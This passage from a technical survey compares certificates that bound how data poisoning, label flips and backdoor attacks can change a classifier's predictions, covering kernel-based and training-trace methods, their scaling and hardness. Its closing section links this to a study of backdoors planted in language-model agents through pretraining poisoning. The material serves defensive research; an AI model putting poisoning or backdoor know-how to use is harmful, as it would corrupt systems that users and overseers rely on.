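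Hayase and Oh computed this kernel from the weights of a network they had already trained on clean data, so it reflected the features the network had learned. The certificates use the infinite-width NTK instead. When Hayase and Oh designed ten poisoned images with that kernel, the success rate on the trained network fell from 72.1% to 23.1%, hardly better than with ordinary poisoned images. When they used the kernel of the same finite network at its random starting weights, the rate was 11.3%. Both sets of images worked well on the kernel models they were designed for. The infinite-width kernel was therefore a poor model of how poisoning affects this network, probably mainly because it leaves out feature learning.

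The kernel models were easier to attack than the network, but this does not show that kernel certificates err on the safe side, because an attack designed for one model usually works less well on another. A certificate guarantees that no attack within the budget works, so it fails for the real network if even one such attack works there but not on the kernel machine. To test this, one could take the ten images that succeeded on 72.1% of the network's test images and measure how often they fool the infinite-width kernel machine. If they mostly fail, the kernel machine would look safe against an attack that works on the real network.

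Kernel theory seems more reliable for general trends. Granziol used kernel regression to study a cluster of p nearly identical poisoned examples, and found that they shift the output for the trigger by

k₀p/(c + kp)

Here k₀ is the kernel value between the trigger input and the poisoned examples, k is the kernel value of a poisoned example with itself, and c measures the regularisation. With c = 10 and both kernel values equal to 1, one poisoned example shifts the output by 0.09, ten shift it by 0.5 and a hundred by 0.91. The theory also predicts that an attack can succeed well before it visibly changes the curvature of the loss with respect to the input.

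As predicted, attacks on 110-layer networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 became more successful as the share of poisoned images grew, and they became effective before the trace appeared. Penalizing the loss's sensitivity to its input weakened the attacks but also reduced accuracy, again as predicted. These qualitative matches don't show that the kernel predicts the exact number of poisoned examples at which a given prediction changes, which a certificate has to do.

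### Pretrained networks

The gap between infinite and finite width disappears if the trained part of the model is linear in its parameters, because the tangent kernel is then constant at any width. This is true of a linear classifier on fixed features from a pretrained network, such as the linear SVM equivalent to ScaLabelCert's CIFAR-10 network. The label-flipping guarantee holds exactly for this classifier, which anyone can build, with no unknown constants or probability of failure. More generally, a user can get the guarantee by replacing the network with the kernel machine itself, if its accuracy and computing requirements are acceptable.

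Fine-tuning, in which all layers of a pretrained network continue to learn, lies between this case and training from scratch. A fixed kernel may describe fine-tuning better than training from scratch, because a pretrained network already has useful features and may not need to change them much. Hayase and Oh's comparison of kernels supports this indirectly, since the kernel taken after training worked far better than the one taken at random initialization. The poisoned images they designed with the kernel also worked better than ordinary poisoned images on ConvNeXt, a pretrained image network that they fine-tuned to separate two ImageNet classes.

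A certificate for fine-tuning would probably have to use the kernel at the pretrained weights. LabelCert could take this kernel as input when there are few labels, but its result would hold for the fine-tuned network only if the kernel changed little for every relabelling within the budget. Success in designing attacks does not show that the kernel meets this condition.

The main results for QPCert, LabelCert and ScaLabelCert come from kernel machines, so they do not show whether the guarantees hold for finite networks. Mohgaonkar and colleagues tested finite classifiers, but with a different certificate, and Chen and colleagues compared networks to SVMs only on clean data.

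LabelCert would make a direct test fairly easy for small graphs. It supplies the labels to flip for each non-robust prediction, so one could retrain ordinary GNNs of increasing width with those labels flipped and count how often the prediction changes. Testing the certified predictions is more important but harder, because the flips that matter for a finite network may not be those that matter for the SVM. With 20 labels and a budget of one flip, however, there are only 20 relabellings, and retraining a small GNN on each would show whether the certified predictions hold for that network and its starting weights.

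## Certificates that follow a finite network through training

The kernel certificates do not establish how far an ordinary network departs from its kernel machine. Another family of methods avoids this question by following the finite network itself through training. At each training step, these methods compute a range for every parameter that contains all the values the attacker could cause it to take. The guarantees need no assumption about the network's width and involve no unknown constants, but the ranges tend to grow until they are too wide to prove anything.

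Two groups published such methods in June 2024. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* introduced Abstract Gradient Training (AGT), and Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2024) presented the other method in *FullCert*.

### A range for every parameter

AGT takes the starting weights and the order of the training data as fixed, so its guarantee applies to one particular training run. Let [L, U] be the range of a parameter, with L = U at the start. At each step, AGT computes a lower limit g₁ and an upper limit g₂ on the average gradient. These limits cover every change the attacker may make to the current batch and every parameter value within the current ranges. With learning rate η, the new range is

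L ← L − ηg₂ and U ← U − ηg₁

If the old ranges contain every parameter value the attacker could have caused, so do the new ones. After the last step, AGT computes lower and upper limits on the network's outputs for a test input. It certifies the prediction if the lower limit for the predicted class is above the upper limit for every other class.

A one-parameter model shows what happens to the ranges. Let f(x) = θx, with the squared loss ½(f(x) − y)². The four training examples all have x = 1 and the label +1, and the attacker may flip one label. The average gradient is θ − ȳ, where the average label ȳ is 1 on clean data and 0.5 after a flip. Training starts at θ = 0 and uses all four examples at every step, with η = 0.5.

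In the first step, the gradient lies between −1 and −0.5, so the range for θ becomes [0.25, 0.5]. Training reaches both ends of this range, giving 0.25 with a flipped label and 0.5 without one.

In the second step, θ can be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.5 and ȳ anywhere from 0.5 to 1. The gradient therefore lies between 0.25 − 1 = −0.75 and 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, and the new range runs from

0.25 − 0.5 × 0 = 0.25 to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.875

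Real training gives 0.375 with the flip and 0.75 without it. The range is too wide because the calculation of its lower end starts from θ = 0.25 but uses the gradient at θ = 0.5, and θ can't have both values at once.

| Step | θ with a flipped label | θ on clean data | AGT's range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.75 | 0.25 to 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.44 | 0.88 | 0.06 to 1.25 |
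| 4 | 0.47 | 0.94 | −0.31 to 1.72 |

For the test input x = 1, the predicted class is the sign of θ. AGT certifies the prediction after three steps but not after four. The prediction is actually safe however long training lasts, because θ settles at 0.5 even with the flipped label.

FullCert uses the same kind of arithmetic, and Lorenz and colleagues proved that its ranges never shrink, because subtracting one range from another adds their widths. They also found that the usual argument that gradient descent converges no longer holds once the range of a parameter overlaps the range of its possible optimal values. In the example, the optimal values are 0.5 and 1, so the ranges overlap after the first step. They conclude that certified training works best with few steps and a low learning rate.

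### From one parameter to a network

For a neural network, AGT first passes ranges forward through the layers. Unlike a certificate for a trained network, it has to allow for unknown weights as well as unknown inputs. AGT also computes a second set of limits with an extension of CROWN, a method that encloses each activation function between two straight lines, and keeps whichever limit is tighter. It then passes ranges backward through the chain rule to bound the gradient of each training example.

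For each parameter, AGT works out how far altering each example in the batch could shift that parameter's gradient, then adds up the r largest effects. The r examples counted as altered can therefore differ between parameters, which no real attack could achieve.

The budget r applies to each batch, not to the whole data set. Suppose the two steps in the example used separate batches of four. The lowest value of θ an attacker could reach after two steps would be 0.5 with one flip in total, by flipping a label in the second batch, and 0.375 with one flip per batch. A certificate for r changes per batch therefore holds against an attacker with r changes in total, but it may be far too pessimistic if training uses many batches.

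### Gradient clipping

If an attacker can replace training examples with anything, an example's gradient in the one-parameter model, x(θx − y), has no upper limit. For such attackers, AGT requires the training algorithm to clip each example's gradient to between −κ and κ. Replacing r examples in a batch of b can then change the average gradient by at most 2κr/b. With κ = 1, replacing one example in the first step above can raise the average gradient from −1 to −0.5, just as flipping a label does. AGT does not need clipping if the attacker can only flip labels or move features by a limited distance.

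Clipping also limits what the network learns from clean examples, so κ affects ordinary accuracy. In one experiment, *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* reports that increasing κ raised certified accuracy and lowered ordinary accuracy. One would expect the opposite from the formula, so the paper's wording may be a mistake.

### Results for range-based certificates

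The researchers tested AGT on four larger data sets. The tasks were to predict household electricity use, recognise handwritten digits (MNIST), detect disease in retinal scans, and predict a car's steering angle from a camera image.

| Data | What training under attack covers | Batch size | Passes over the data | Seconds per step, ordinary training | Seconds per step, AGT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
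| Electricity use | whole network, usually one hidden layer of 50 neurons | 10,000 | 1 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| MNIST | classifier on 32 features per image | 60,000 | 3 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Retinal scans | final dense layers | 6,000 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.96 |
| Steering | final dense layers | 10,000 | 2 | 42 | 53 |

AGT takes much less computation than solving a mixed-integer program, although it made each training step almost ten times slower on the retinal scans. The experiments used larger batches and fewer passes over the data than ordinary training does. The researchers explain that AGT often needs such settings to prove anything useful, because a fixed number of poisoned examples has less effect in a larger batch. On MNIST, the batch was the entire training set, so each pass was a single gradient step, and the certificate covers only three steps.

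AGT never certified more than partition aggregation on MNIST with flipped labels, and it beat randomised smoothing only for small numbers of flips. Partition aggregation needed 3,000 models, while AGT certifies a single one.

The experiment on retinal scans had a more useful result. The researchers trained a convolutional network on clean scans that did not include the rarest disease class, drusen (deposits under the retina). They then fine-tuned its dense layers on batches of 6,000 scans, half of which showed drusen and might be poisoned. If the attacker could only change labels, the guaranteed accuracy stayed above that of the original network until about 600 scans per batch (a fifth of the drusen scans) were mislabelled. Beyond that point, a cautious user would be better off without the new data. If the attacker could instead alter pixels by up to 0.02, the limit was about 500 scans.

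The guarantees were much weaker for backdoor attacks. Changing test images by up to 0.009 per pixel brought the guaranteed accuracy below 50%, even with no poisoned training data.

In FullCert's threat model, the attacker can change every feature of every training example, and of the test input, by up to δ. Lorenz and colleagues trained networks from scratch on two small binary classification tasks. Certified accuracy reached 75% at δ = 0.001 on Two-Moons, a set of points arranged in two interleaving half circles, and 60% at δ = 0.0001 on distinguishing handwritten ones from sevens. Guessing would give about 50% on both. The results improved when a network was first trained on 100 clean examples, since it then needed less training under attack.

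They also note that their software does not control for rounding errors, which could in principle invalidate a certificate, though they expect the effect to be negligible.

### Solving each step exactly

The needless growth in the one-parameter example disappears if one simplifies the update before computing its range. The new value is

θ − 0.5(θ − ȳ) = 0.5θ + 0.5ȳ

where θ appears only once. After two steps the range is now [0.375, 0.75], and its ends match the results of real training at every later step as well.

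*MIBP-Cert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024) does the equivalent for networks. It writes a complete training step, including the forward pass, hinge loss, gradients and update, as an optimisation problem. The ReLU and the hinge loss are encoded with on/off variables, as in the kernel certificates, but the problem also contains products of unknown weights and unknown inputs. A solver finds the smallest and largest new value of each parameter, so it must run 2p times per step for a network with p parameters.

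The method carries only the resulting ranges over to the next step. It loses track of which parameter values can occur together and which examples the attacker altered earlier, so it remains incomplete. Lorenz and colleagues argue that training with these ranges stays stable, but their argument assumes a convex loss, which networks with hidden layers do not have.

The table shows certified accuracy on Two-Moons, in percent, for different limits δ on how far the features can move.

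| Method | δ = 0.0001 | δ = 0.001 | δ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGT | 83.8 | 82.3 | 69.0 |
| FullCert | 83.9 | 82.2 | 71.5 |
| MIBP-Cert | 83.3 | 82.0 | 81.4 |

The three methods perform equally well for small changes, and MIBP-Cert leads by about ten points at the largest δ. Lorenz and colleagues report that MIBP-Cert's results vary much less between random seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.06 at δ = 0.01 compared with 11.2 for FullCert, though the first figure may be a fraction and the second in percentage points. AGT's standard deviation is listed as 0.10, which would be surprisingly small for a method so similar to FullCert. On a small breast cancer data set, MIBP-Cert certified 94% at δ = 0.001 and 51% at δ = 0.01, while FullCert certified 83% and 38%.

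MIBP-Cert represents the attacker's options as constraints in the program, so it can also handle unintentional errors. Lorenz and colleagues trained a classifier on a health survey of 714 adults over 50, some of whom had skipped questions about their mental health. They certified that 98.6% of the test predictions would stay the same whatever the missing answers were, and that 91.5% would if respondents might have rated their mental health one level too high. The classifier was only 56.3% accurate, so these certificates mostly guarantee that predictions are stable, not that they are correct.

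*Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, November 2025) extended AGT in a similar direction. The new version can compute its limits by linear or mixed-integer programming as well as with simple ranges, and it can describe the reachable parameters by shapes other than boxes. It also covers the related problems of machine unlearning, which concerns how a model would behave if certain examples had never been in its training data, and differential privacy, which limits how much a model reveals about any one person's data, usually by adding random noise. If a certificate proves that replacing one example cannot change a prediction much, less noise is needed to hide that person's contribution.

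MIBP-Cert certifies the whole of training, although the work discussed above describes its analysis as confined to a single training iteration. Each of MIBP-Cert's programs covers only one step, but the method solves a new set of programs for every step.

### One program for the whole of training

In February 2026, Sosnin and colleagues removed the remaining looseness by putting the attack, every training step and the test predictions into a single program. Each training example i has a switch sᵢ that is 1 if the attacker alters it. If features may move by up to δ, the constraints on the data are

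xᵢ − δsᵢ ≤ x̃ᵢ ≤ xᵢ + δsᵢ and Σᵢ sᵢ ≤ r

The same altered examples x̃ᵢ appear in every step that uses them, so the attacker cannot change them between steps, and the budget applies to the whole data set. Further constraints set the parameters after each step to the previous parameters minus η times the average gradient. The program maximises the number of errors on the test set, which makes the result a collective certificate. The optimisation problem is a mixed-integer quadratic program because the forward and backward passes multiply unknowns together.

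Any solution that satisfies the constraints is an attack that works on this training run. The solver also keeps an upper limit on how many errors any attack could cause, and this limit is a valid certificate even if the solver runs out of time. If the solver finds an attack that causes as many errors as the limit allows, the limit is the exact worst case. The program needs big-M constants for its switches, and ranges like those AGT computes can provide them.

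So far the experiments cover only very small problems. Every model was a single linear layer, with at most 11 parameters.

| Data | Features | Training examples | Test examples | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris, two classes | 4 | 80 | 20 | replace 8 examples |
| Diabetes (regression) | 10 | 320 | 89 | change 50 labels by up to 0.5 |
| Half-moons | 9 | 100 | 40 | flip labels |

On the iris data, training consisted of four passes in batches of 20, for a total of 16 steps. The solver had an hour and eight processor threads for each problem. On the half-moons data, it found the exact answer within that time only when the attacker had at most five flips.

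Exhaustive search can handle roughly one fewer flipped label than the program. There are about 4 million ways to flip up to four of 100 labels, and about 75 million more ways to flip exactly five. Sosnin and colleagues use a search that retrains many models at once on a graphics processor, and they say it can try every relabelling for budgets of up to about four flips. The program has a much greater advantage when the attacker can alter features or replace examples, because there are then infinitely many possible data sets.

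The earlier incomplete methods certified nothing in any of these settings, which Sosnin and colleagues attribute to the small data sets. An exact answer is therefore an improvement here. But LabelCert is also exact for linear classifiers, so it could certify a similar classifier against flipped labels. LabelCert assumes training has reached its optimum, whereas the new program follows a given number of gradient steps. The new program's constraints allow for hidden layers, but the experiments did not include any.

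### Comparison with ScaLabelCert

AGT, a method for finite networks, certified less than ScaLabelCert on CIFAR-10. Mohgaonkar and colleagues found a clear gap at every clipping level κ they tried, and they attribute it to AGT's loose ranges.

That is probably the main reason, especially since AGT's limits are weaker with ten classes than with two. But the two certificates were for different classifiers. AGT certified a finite linear layer after two passes over the data with clipped gradients, while ScaLabelCert certified the classifier based on class averages. Both classifiers are linear in the SimCLR features, but one may be harder to attack than the other.

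ScaLabelCert and AGT should both work on the same classifier. Suppose a linear layer without biases starts with all weights at zero and takes one gradient step on the full training set, using the cross-entropy loss and no clipping. Before the step, the layer gives each of the ten classes a probability of one tenth. After it, the weights for a class are proportional to the sum of the feature vectors labelled with that class, minus a tenth of the sum over all images. The subtracted part is the same for every class, so the layer makes exactly the predictions that ScaLabelCert certifies. Since ScaLabelCert is exact, any difference between the two certificates would come from AGT's looseness.

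### Which certificate was first

Several of these methods come with a claim to be the first of their kind. The table lists them by date.

| Method | Date | Networks | What the attacker changes | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGT | June 2024 | finite | labels, features or whole examples | incomplete |
| FullCert | June 2024 | finite | features | incomplete |
| QPCert | July 2024 | infinitely wide | features | incomplete |
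| LabelCert | late 2024 | infinitely wide | labels | exact |
| MIBP-Cert | December 2024 | finite | features, with flexible constraints | incomplete |
| Exact training program | February 2026 | finite, tested on linear models | labels, features or whole examples | exact |
| ScaLabelCert | April 2026 | infinitely wide | labels | exact and fast |

The QPCert paper's claim to the first white-box poisoning certificate for neural networks is too broad, since AGT and FullCert came out a month earlier. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* describes QPCert as concurrent work. Among the methods in the table, QPCert was the first for infinitely wide networks and for graph networks.

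*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, the journal version of the AGT paper, claims in its abstract that AGT was the first framework to give guarantees without modifying the model or the learning algorithm. This can be true only for models trained by gradient descent, because the 2019 certificate for decision trees also left the learning algorithm unchanged. Even for these models the claim needs qualifying, since training has to include clipping if the attacker can replace whole examples. Lorenz and colleagues claim the first deterministic certificate against changes to both the training data and the test input. AGT also covers this combination and appeared in the same month.

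The two claims to the first exact certificate are compatible, because LabelCert's is for infinitely wide networks and the 2026 program's is for finite ones. Sosnin and colleagues acknowledge LabelCert but write that its guarantees may be incomplete for finite networks. This understates the problem, as does LabelCert's own description. Mohgaonkar and colleagues credit LabelCert with the first exact certificate and claim only that ScaLabelCert is the first exact certificate that takes polynomial time.

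## Why the certificates scale poorly

In the worst case, LabelCert's running time grows exponentially with the number of training labels, and in practice it handles a few hundred labels at most. ScaLabelCert handles 50,000 labels on an ordinary computer. Several obstacles cause this difference, and each faster method removes only some of them.

### Searching over the states of training examples

Each SVM training example can be in one of three states, so m examples have 3ᵐ combinations of states. If a program had to examine every combination, a computer a thousand times faster could handle only about six more examples in the same time.

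For QPCert, this search is the main computational difficulty, because fixing the states leaves only a linear program, which is easy to solve. In LabelCert the attacker also chooses the labels, so 20 labels and a budget of four flips give about 22 trillion combinations of labels and states, though most of them are impossible. For any given labels, training is a convex problem, and an ordinary SVM solver finds suitable weights in milliseconds. Much of LabelCert's search therefore comes from writing training as a list of switches rather than from the attacker's choices.

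Solvers for mixed-integer programs use branch and bound to skip most combinations. The solver first lets every binary variable take any value between 0 and 1, which gives a linear program whose minimum is at or below the true minimum. If the linear program's minimum is above zero, the prediction is robust. Otherwise, the solver fixes one variable at 0 and then at 1, and repeats the calculation for each case.

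In the two-point example with C = 1, suppose the attacker may not flip any labels, so the correct answer is the clean output, 0.39. LabelCert's first linear program gives a minimum of −0.31. The solver can then branch on the switch that puts the first point's weight at the cap. The program has no solution with the switch on, and its minimum rises to 0.28 with the switch off, which proves that the output stays positive. This takes three linear programs, although there are nine combinations of states.

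Larger budgets weaken the first bound further. In the first linear program, a label can be 0 instead of +1 or −1, which uses only half a flip. A budget of one flip therefore lets the program set two labels to 0. The solver then has to branch more to rule out these impossible attacks.

### The size of the programs

For two classes, QPCert's program has 2m binary variables and LabelCert's has 3m. With K classes, Sabanayagam and colleagues count 3Km + K − 1 for the exact version of LabelCert. The program also needs a variable for each product Rᵢⱼ, and the number of these variables grows with the square of m. The last two rows of the table are hypothetical.

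| Task for LabelCert | Labels | Classes | Binary variables | Products Rᵢⱼ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML, two classes | 20 | 2 | 60 | 400 |
| Cora-ML | 70 | 7 | 1,476 | 34,300 |
| Citeseer | 120 | 6 | 2,165 | 86,400 |
| Two classes, 60,000 labels | 60,000 | 2 | 180,000 | 3.6 billion |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 10 | 1,500,009 | 25 billion |

The number of unlabelled nodes hardly affects how well the certificates scale. LabelCert could certify predictions on the two-class WikiCS graph, which has more nodes than Cora-ML or Citeseer, because it used so few labels.

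Running time depends on more than the program's size. The exact program for Cora-ML is smaller than the one for Citeseer, but only the Citeseer program finished in a reasonable time. Sabanayagam and colleagues attribute this to the larger values of C on Cora-ML. For the GCN, C was 0.004 on Cora-ML and 0.0001 on Citeseer.

LabelCert's big-M constants suggest why C matters so much. The constant that limits how far example i can exceed the margin is

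Mᵤ = C Σⱼ |Qᵢⱼ| − 1

It is zero or negative exactly when row i of the kernel matrix meets ScaLabelCert's condition on C. If every row does, the solver can set all the weights to C at the start and has only the labels left to choose. This happens if the kernel values in each row have an average size of at most 83 on Citeseer, or about 3.6 on Cora-ML. ScaLabelCert's sorting may therefore already have been able to give the exact answer for the Citeseer networks almost immediately, which could be checked by adding up each row of the kernel matrix.

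The kernel matrix also has m² entries. This growth is polynomial, so it is a much milder problem than the search, but it matters for large data sets. At eight bytes per entry, the matrix takes 20 gigabytes for 50,000 examples and 8 terabytes for a million.

### Measured running times

Sabanayagam and colleagues ran LabelCert on ordinary processors with the commercial solver Gurobi. Mohgaonkar and colleagues also used ordinary processors for EnsembleCert, except when computing the kernels, a step their figures don't include.

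| Certificate | Data | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| LabelCert, one prediction | Cora-ML and Citeseer, two classes | seconds to minutes | under 2 GB |
| LabelCert, one prediction, exact | Citeseer, six classes | 1 to 30 minutes | up to 3 GB |
| LabelCert, one prediction, incomplete | Cora-ML, seven classes | about 20 minutes, rarely up to 6 hours | not reported |
| LabelCert, 50 predictions together | Cora-ML, two classes | 4.2 hours on average, up to 3 days | 2.8 GB on average, up to 25 GB |
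| EnsembleCert, one prediction | CIFAR-10 | 5 seconds to just under 2 minutes | not reported |
| EnsembleCert, one prediction | MNIST | 8 seconds to about 4 minutes | not reported |

Certifying one node takes 20 minutes on two processors, so certifying all 2,740 unlabelled nodes of Cora-ML would take 38 days for a single network and budget. The collective certificate takes much longer to compute than a certificate for a single prediction, but it covers 50 nodes at once, so it takes about five minutes per node.

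Brute force may well be faster for the collective results. If retraining an SVM takes one to ten milliseconds, trying all 1,048,576 ways to label 20 nodes would take between 17 minutes and three hours, and would give both kinds of certificate for every budget. The collective program takes 4.2 hours on average for one budget. But with 40 labels, brute force would take about 35 years even at one millisecond per SVM.

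For large ensembles, EnsembleCert's running time grows with the square of the number of members. At the rates in the table, certifying all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would take about 14 hours with 50 members and two weeks with 500. The calculations for different images are independent, so they can run in parallel.

### What is proved to be hard

Long running times do not prove that a problem is hard, since a better method might exist. The papers mostly argue for hardness from general classes of problems. Gosch and colleagues cite a 1985 proof that bilevel problems are NP-hard even if both levels are linear, and Sabanayagam and colleagues point out that solving mixed-integer programs is NP-hard. But some problems in a hard class can be easy. For small C, for example, ScaLabelCert takes about m log m steps to solve a problem that LabelCert writes as a mixed-integer program.

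The same caution applies to Mohgaonkar and colleagues' claim about EnsembleCert that it is NP-hard to find the fewest flips that make an SVM predict a particular class. They support the claim by counting the binary variables in their integer program. The count shows that trying every combination is slow, but it does not rule out a faster method.

For a fixed number of flips r, certifying a single SVM prediction is not NP-hard in the usual sense, because one can retrain the SVM on every relabelling and the number of relabellings grows polynomially, roughly as mʳ. Retraining on all of them is still impractical, since there are about 20 trillion ways to flip three of 50,000 labels. Certifying a single prediction could be NP-hard only if the number of flips grows with the data set, as it does when the attacker controls a fixed fraction of the labels.

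Collective certification, by contrast, is NP-hard even for a linear SVM with small C. This follows from a short comparison with a standard NP-hard problem called maximum coverage, in which one chooses r sets that together contain as many elements as possible:

- Let each set be a training example with the label +1, and each element a test input. Give every training example a feature of its own, with the value 1.
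- For a test input that belongs to n sets, set the features of those sets to 1 and the features of the other sets to 0.
- Add one more training example with the label −1 and its own feature, and give the test input the value n − 1 for that feature.

The training examples are perpendicular, so all the weights are equal if C is at most 1. Apart from the factor C, the output for the test input is n − (n − 1) = 1. Flipping the label of any set that contains the input lowers the output to −1 or less, and flipping the additional example never helps. An attacker who wants to reverse as many predictions as possible with r flips therefore has to solve maximum coverage. Sorting still certifies each prediction separately, so the difficulty comes entirely from using the same flips for all predictions.

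### What each restriction buys

Training with the squared loss removes the search over states, because the weights in kernel regression do not depend on the labels. But regression still requires the full training kernel, whose computational demands kept Mohgaonkar and colleagues from running regression on all of CIFAR-10 at once.

That cost looks avoidable for their CIFAR-10 network. Its kernel is twice the inner product of the features, and for such a kernel the regression weights for a test input t are

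w = 2X(2XᵀX + λI)⁻¹t

where X has one row of features per training image. The matrix to invert has one row per feature, not one per image. The exact certificate should therefore be affordable for regression on all 50,000 images, at any strength of regularisation. This would allow a fairer test of whether partitioning helps. The shortcut does not work for kernels with ReLU layers.

With the hinge loss, a small C makes even the training kernel unnecessary, but the user has to accept a strongly regularised classifier.

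Partitioning makes each training problem smaller, but it needs enough data to divide. In their work on ST-GPA, Gosch and colleagues consider Cora-ML with 40% of its nodes labeled. Dividing these labels among 281 ensemble members gives each about four labels for a seven-class task, and even then the vote could withstand at most 140 flips.

Giving up exactness can also make certification much faster. For seven-class Cora-ML, the incomplete version of LabelCert replaces a single program with 1,476 binary variables by seven programs with 210 each. Worst-case solving time grows exponentially with the size of a program, so seven small programs are far easier to solve than one large one. On Citeseer, the incomplete version lost almost no certified accuracy, but this is not guaranteed on other data.

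### Why altered features are harder

When the attacker alters features, a solver can finish its work and still prove nothing, because the limits on the kernel values are too wide. Suppose feature vectors have length 1, with entries of roughly random size, and each of d features may change by up to δ. QPCert's limit on the shift of an inner product between two unverified examples is then about

1.6δ√d + δ²d

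For the 384 features of the Cora-ML abstracts and δ = 0.01, this gives the shift of 0.35 found earlier. Doubling δ raises it to 0.78. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and with that many features and δ = 0.01 the shift is 1.19, although the inner product itself cannot exceed 1 on clean data. The effect of dimension depends on how the attack is measured. If δ shrinks in proportion to the size of a typical entry, the shift stays the same as the dimension grows. If δ limits how far each input can move in Euclidean distance, the shift is at most 2δ + δ² in any dimension.

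More training examples also loosen the proof. Each condition in QPCert's program adds up m products of a weight and a kernel value. If every kernel value can vary over an interval of width b, the total can vary by up to C·m·b. With C = 0.01, that is 0.8b for the 80 labels of the synthetic graphs, but 500b for 50,000 labels, which would far exceed the margin of 1. To prevent this, C has to fall roughly in proportion to 1/m.

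The shortcuts for flipped labels do not carry over directly to altered examples. In kernel regression, the weights depend on the inverse of the kernel matrix, which the attacker can now change. Partition aggregation does cover altered examples, but the usual rule counts a tiny change to an image the same as a complete replacement. EnsembleCert could use the limit δ, but it would need a good certificate for each ensemble member. Mohgaonkar and colleagues call efficient certificates of this kind an open challenge.

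A small C seems to solve part of this problem for a network that processes each example separately. One can choose C small enough to meet ScaLabelCert's condition for every kernel matrix within the attacker's reach. All the weights then stay equal to C, and the output is proportional to

Σᵢ yᵢ Q(t, x̃ᵢ)

Each altered example x̃ᵢ appears in only one term, so the attacker does best by making each term as harmful as possible on its own, starting with the examples where this does the most harm. Pairs of training examples don't need separate bounds, and the answer is exact if a single kernel value can be minimised exactly.

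In the circle example, if the attacker can turn all five training points by up to 10 degrees, the worst turn for each point lowers the total from 4.33 to 3.58. The prediction is then robust for any C up to about 0.14. Mohgaonkar and colleagues do not pursue this extension.

It would not be enough for the main applications so far. In a graph network, one altered node can change several terms at once, and altered neighbours of the test node multiply with altered neighbours of the training nodes. For images, the classifier works on features from a pretrained network, so one would have to bound how far small pixel changes can move those features and ensure that the attacker's images did not influence the pretraining.

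### The largest certified settings

The table gives the largest training set, by number of labels, for several of the methods.

| Method | Guarantee | Data | Labels | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LabelCert | exact | Citeseer | 120 | infinitely wide graph networks |
| QPCert | incomplete | Cora-ML | 140 | infinitely wide graph networks |
| ST-GPA | incomplete | ogbn-arxiv | 9,600 | ensemble of finite graph networks |
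| ScaLabelCert | exact | MNIST | 60,000 | infinitely wide network with one convolutional layer, on fixed features |
| Partition aggregation | incomplete | ImageNet, small images | 1.28 million | 16 finite networks |

The ImageNet ensemble has by far the most data, but it has 16 members, so the voting rule can certify at most eight changes. Exact certificates that follow a finite network's training have so far covered models with at most 11 parameters.

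In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, the 2026 study of poisoned agents described at the start, Hu and colleagues trained language models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. A language model learns to predict each token from those before it, so every token acts as a label. With 100 billion labels, about 1.7 million times as many as in MNIST, the kernel matrix would have 10²² entries.

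A large computer cluster could sort 100 billion contributions, so the number of labels alone does not rule out a certificate like ScaLabelCert. The greater obstacle is that the certificate requires a model with a small C and a fixed kernel, which would choose each next token by a weighted vote over all the training text, using similarities set before training. Current language models learn these similarities from the same text that an attacker can poison.
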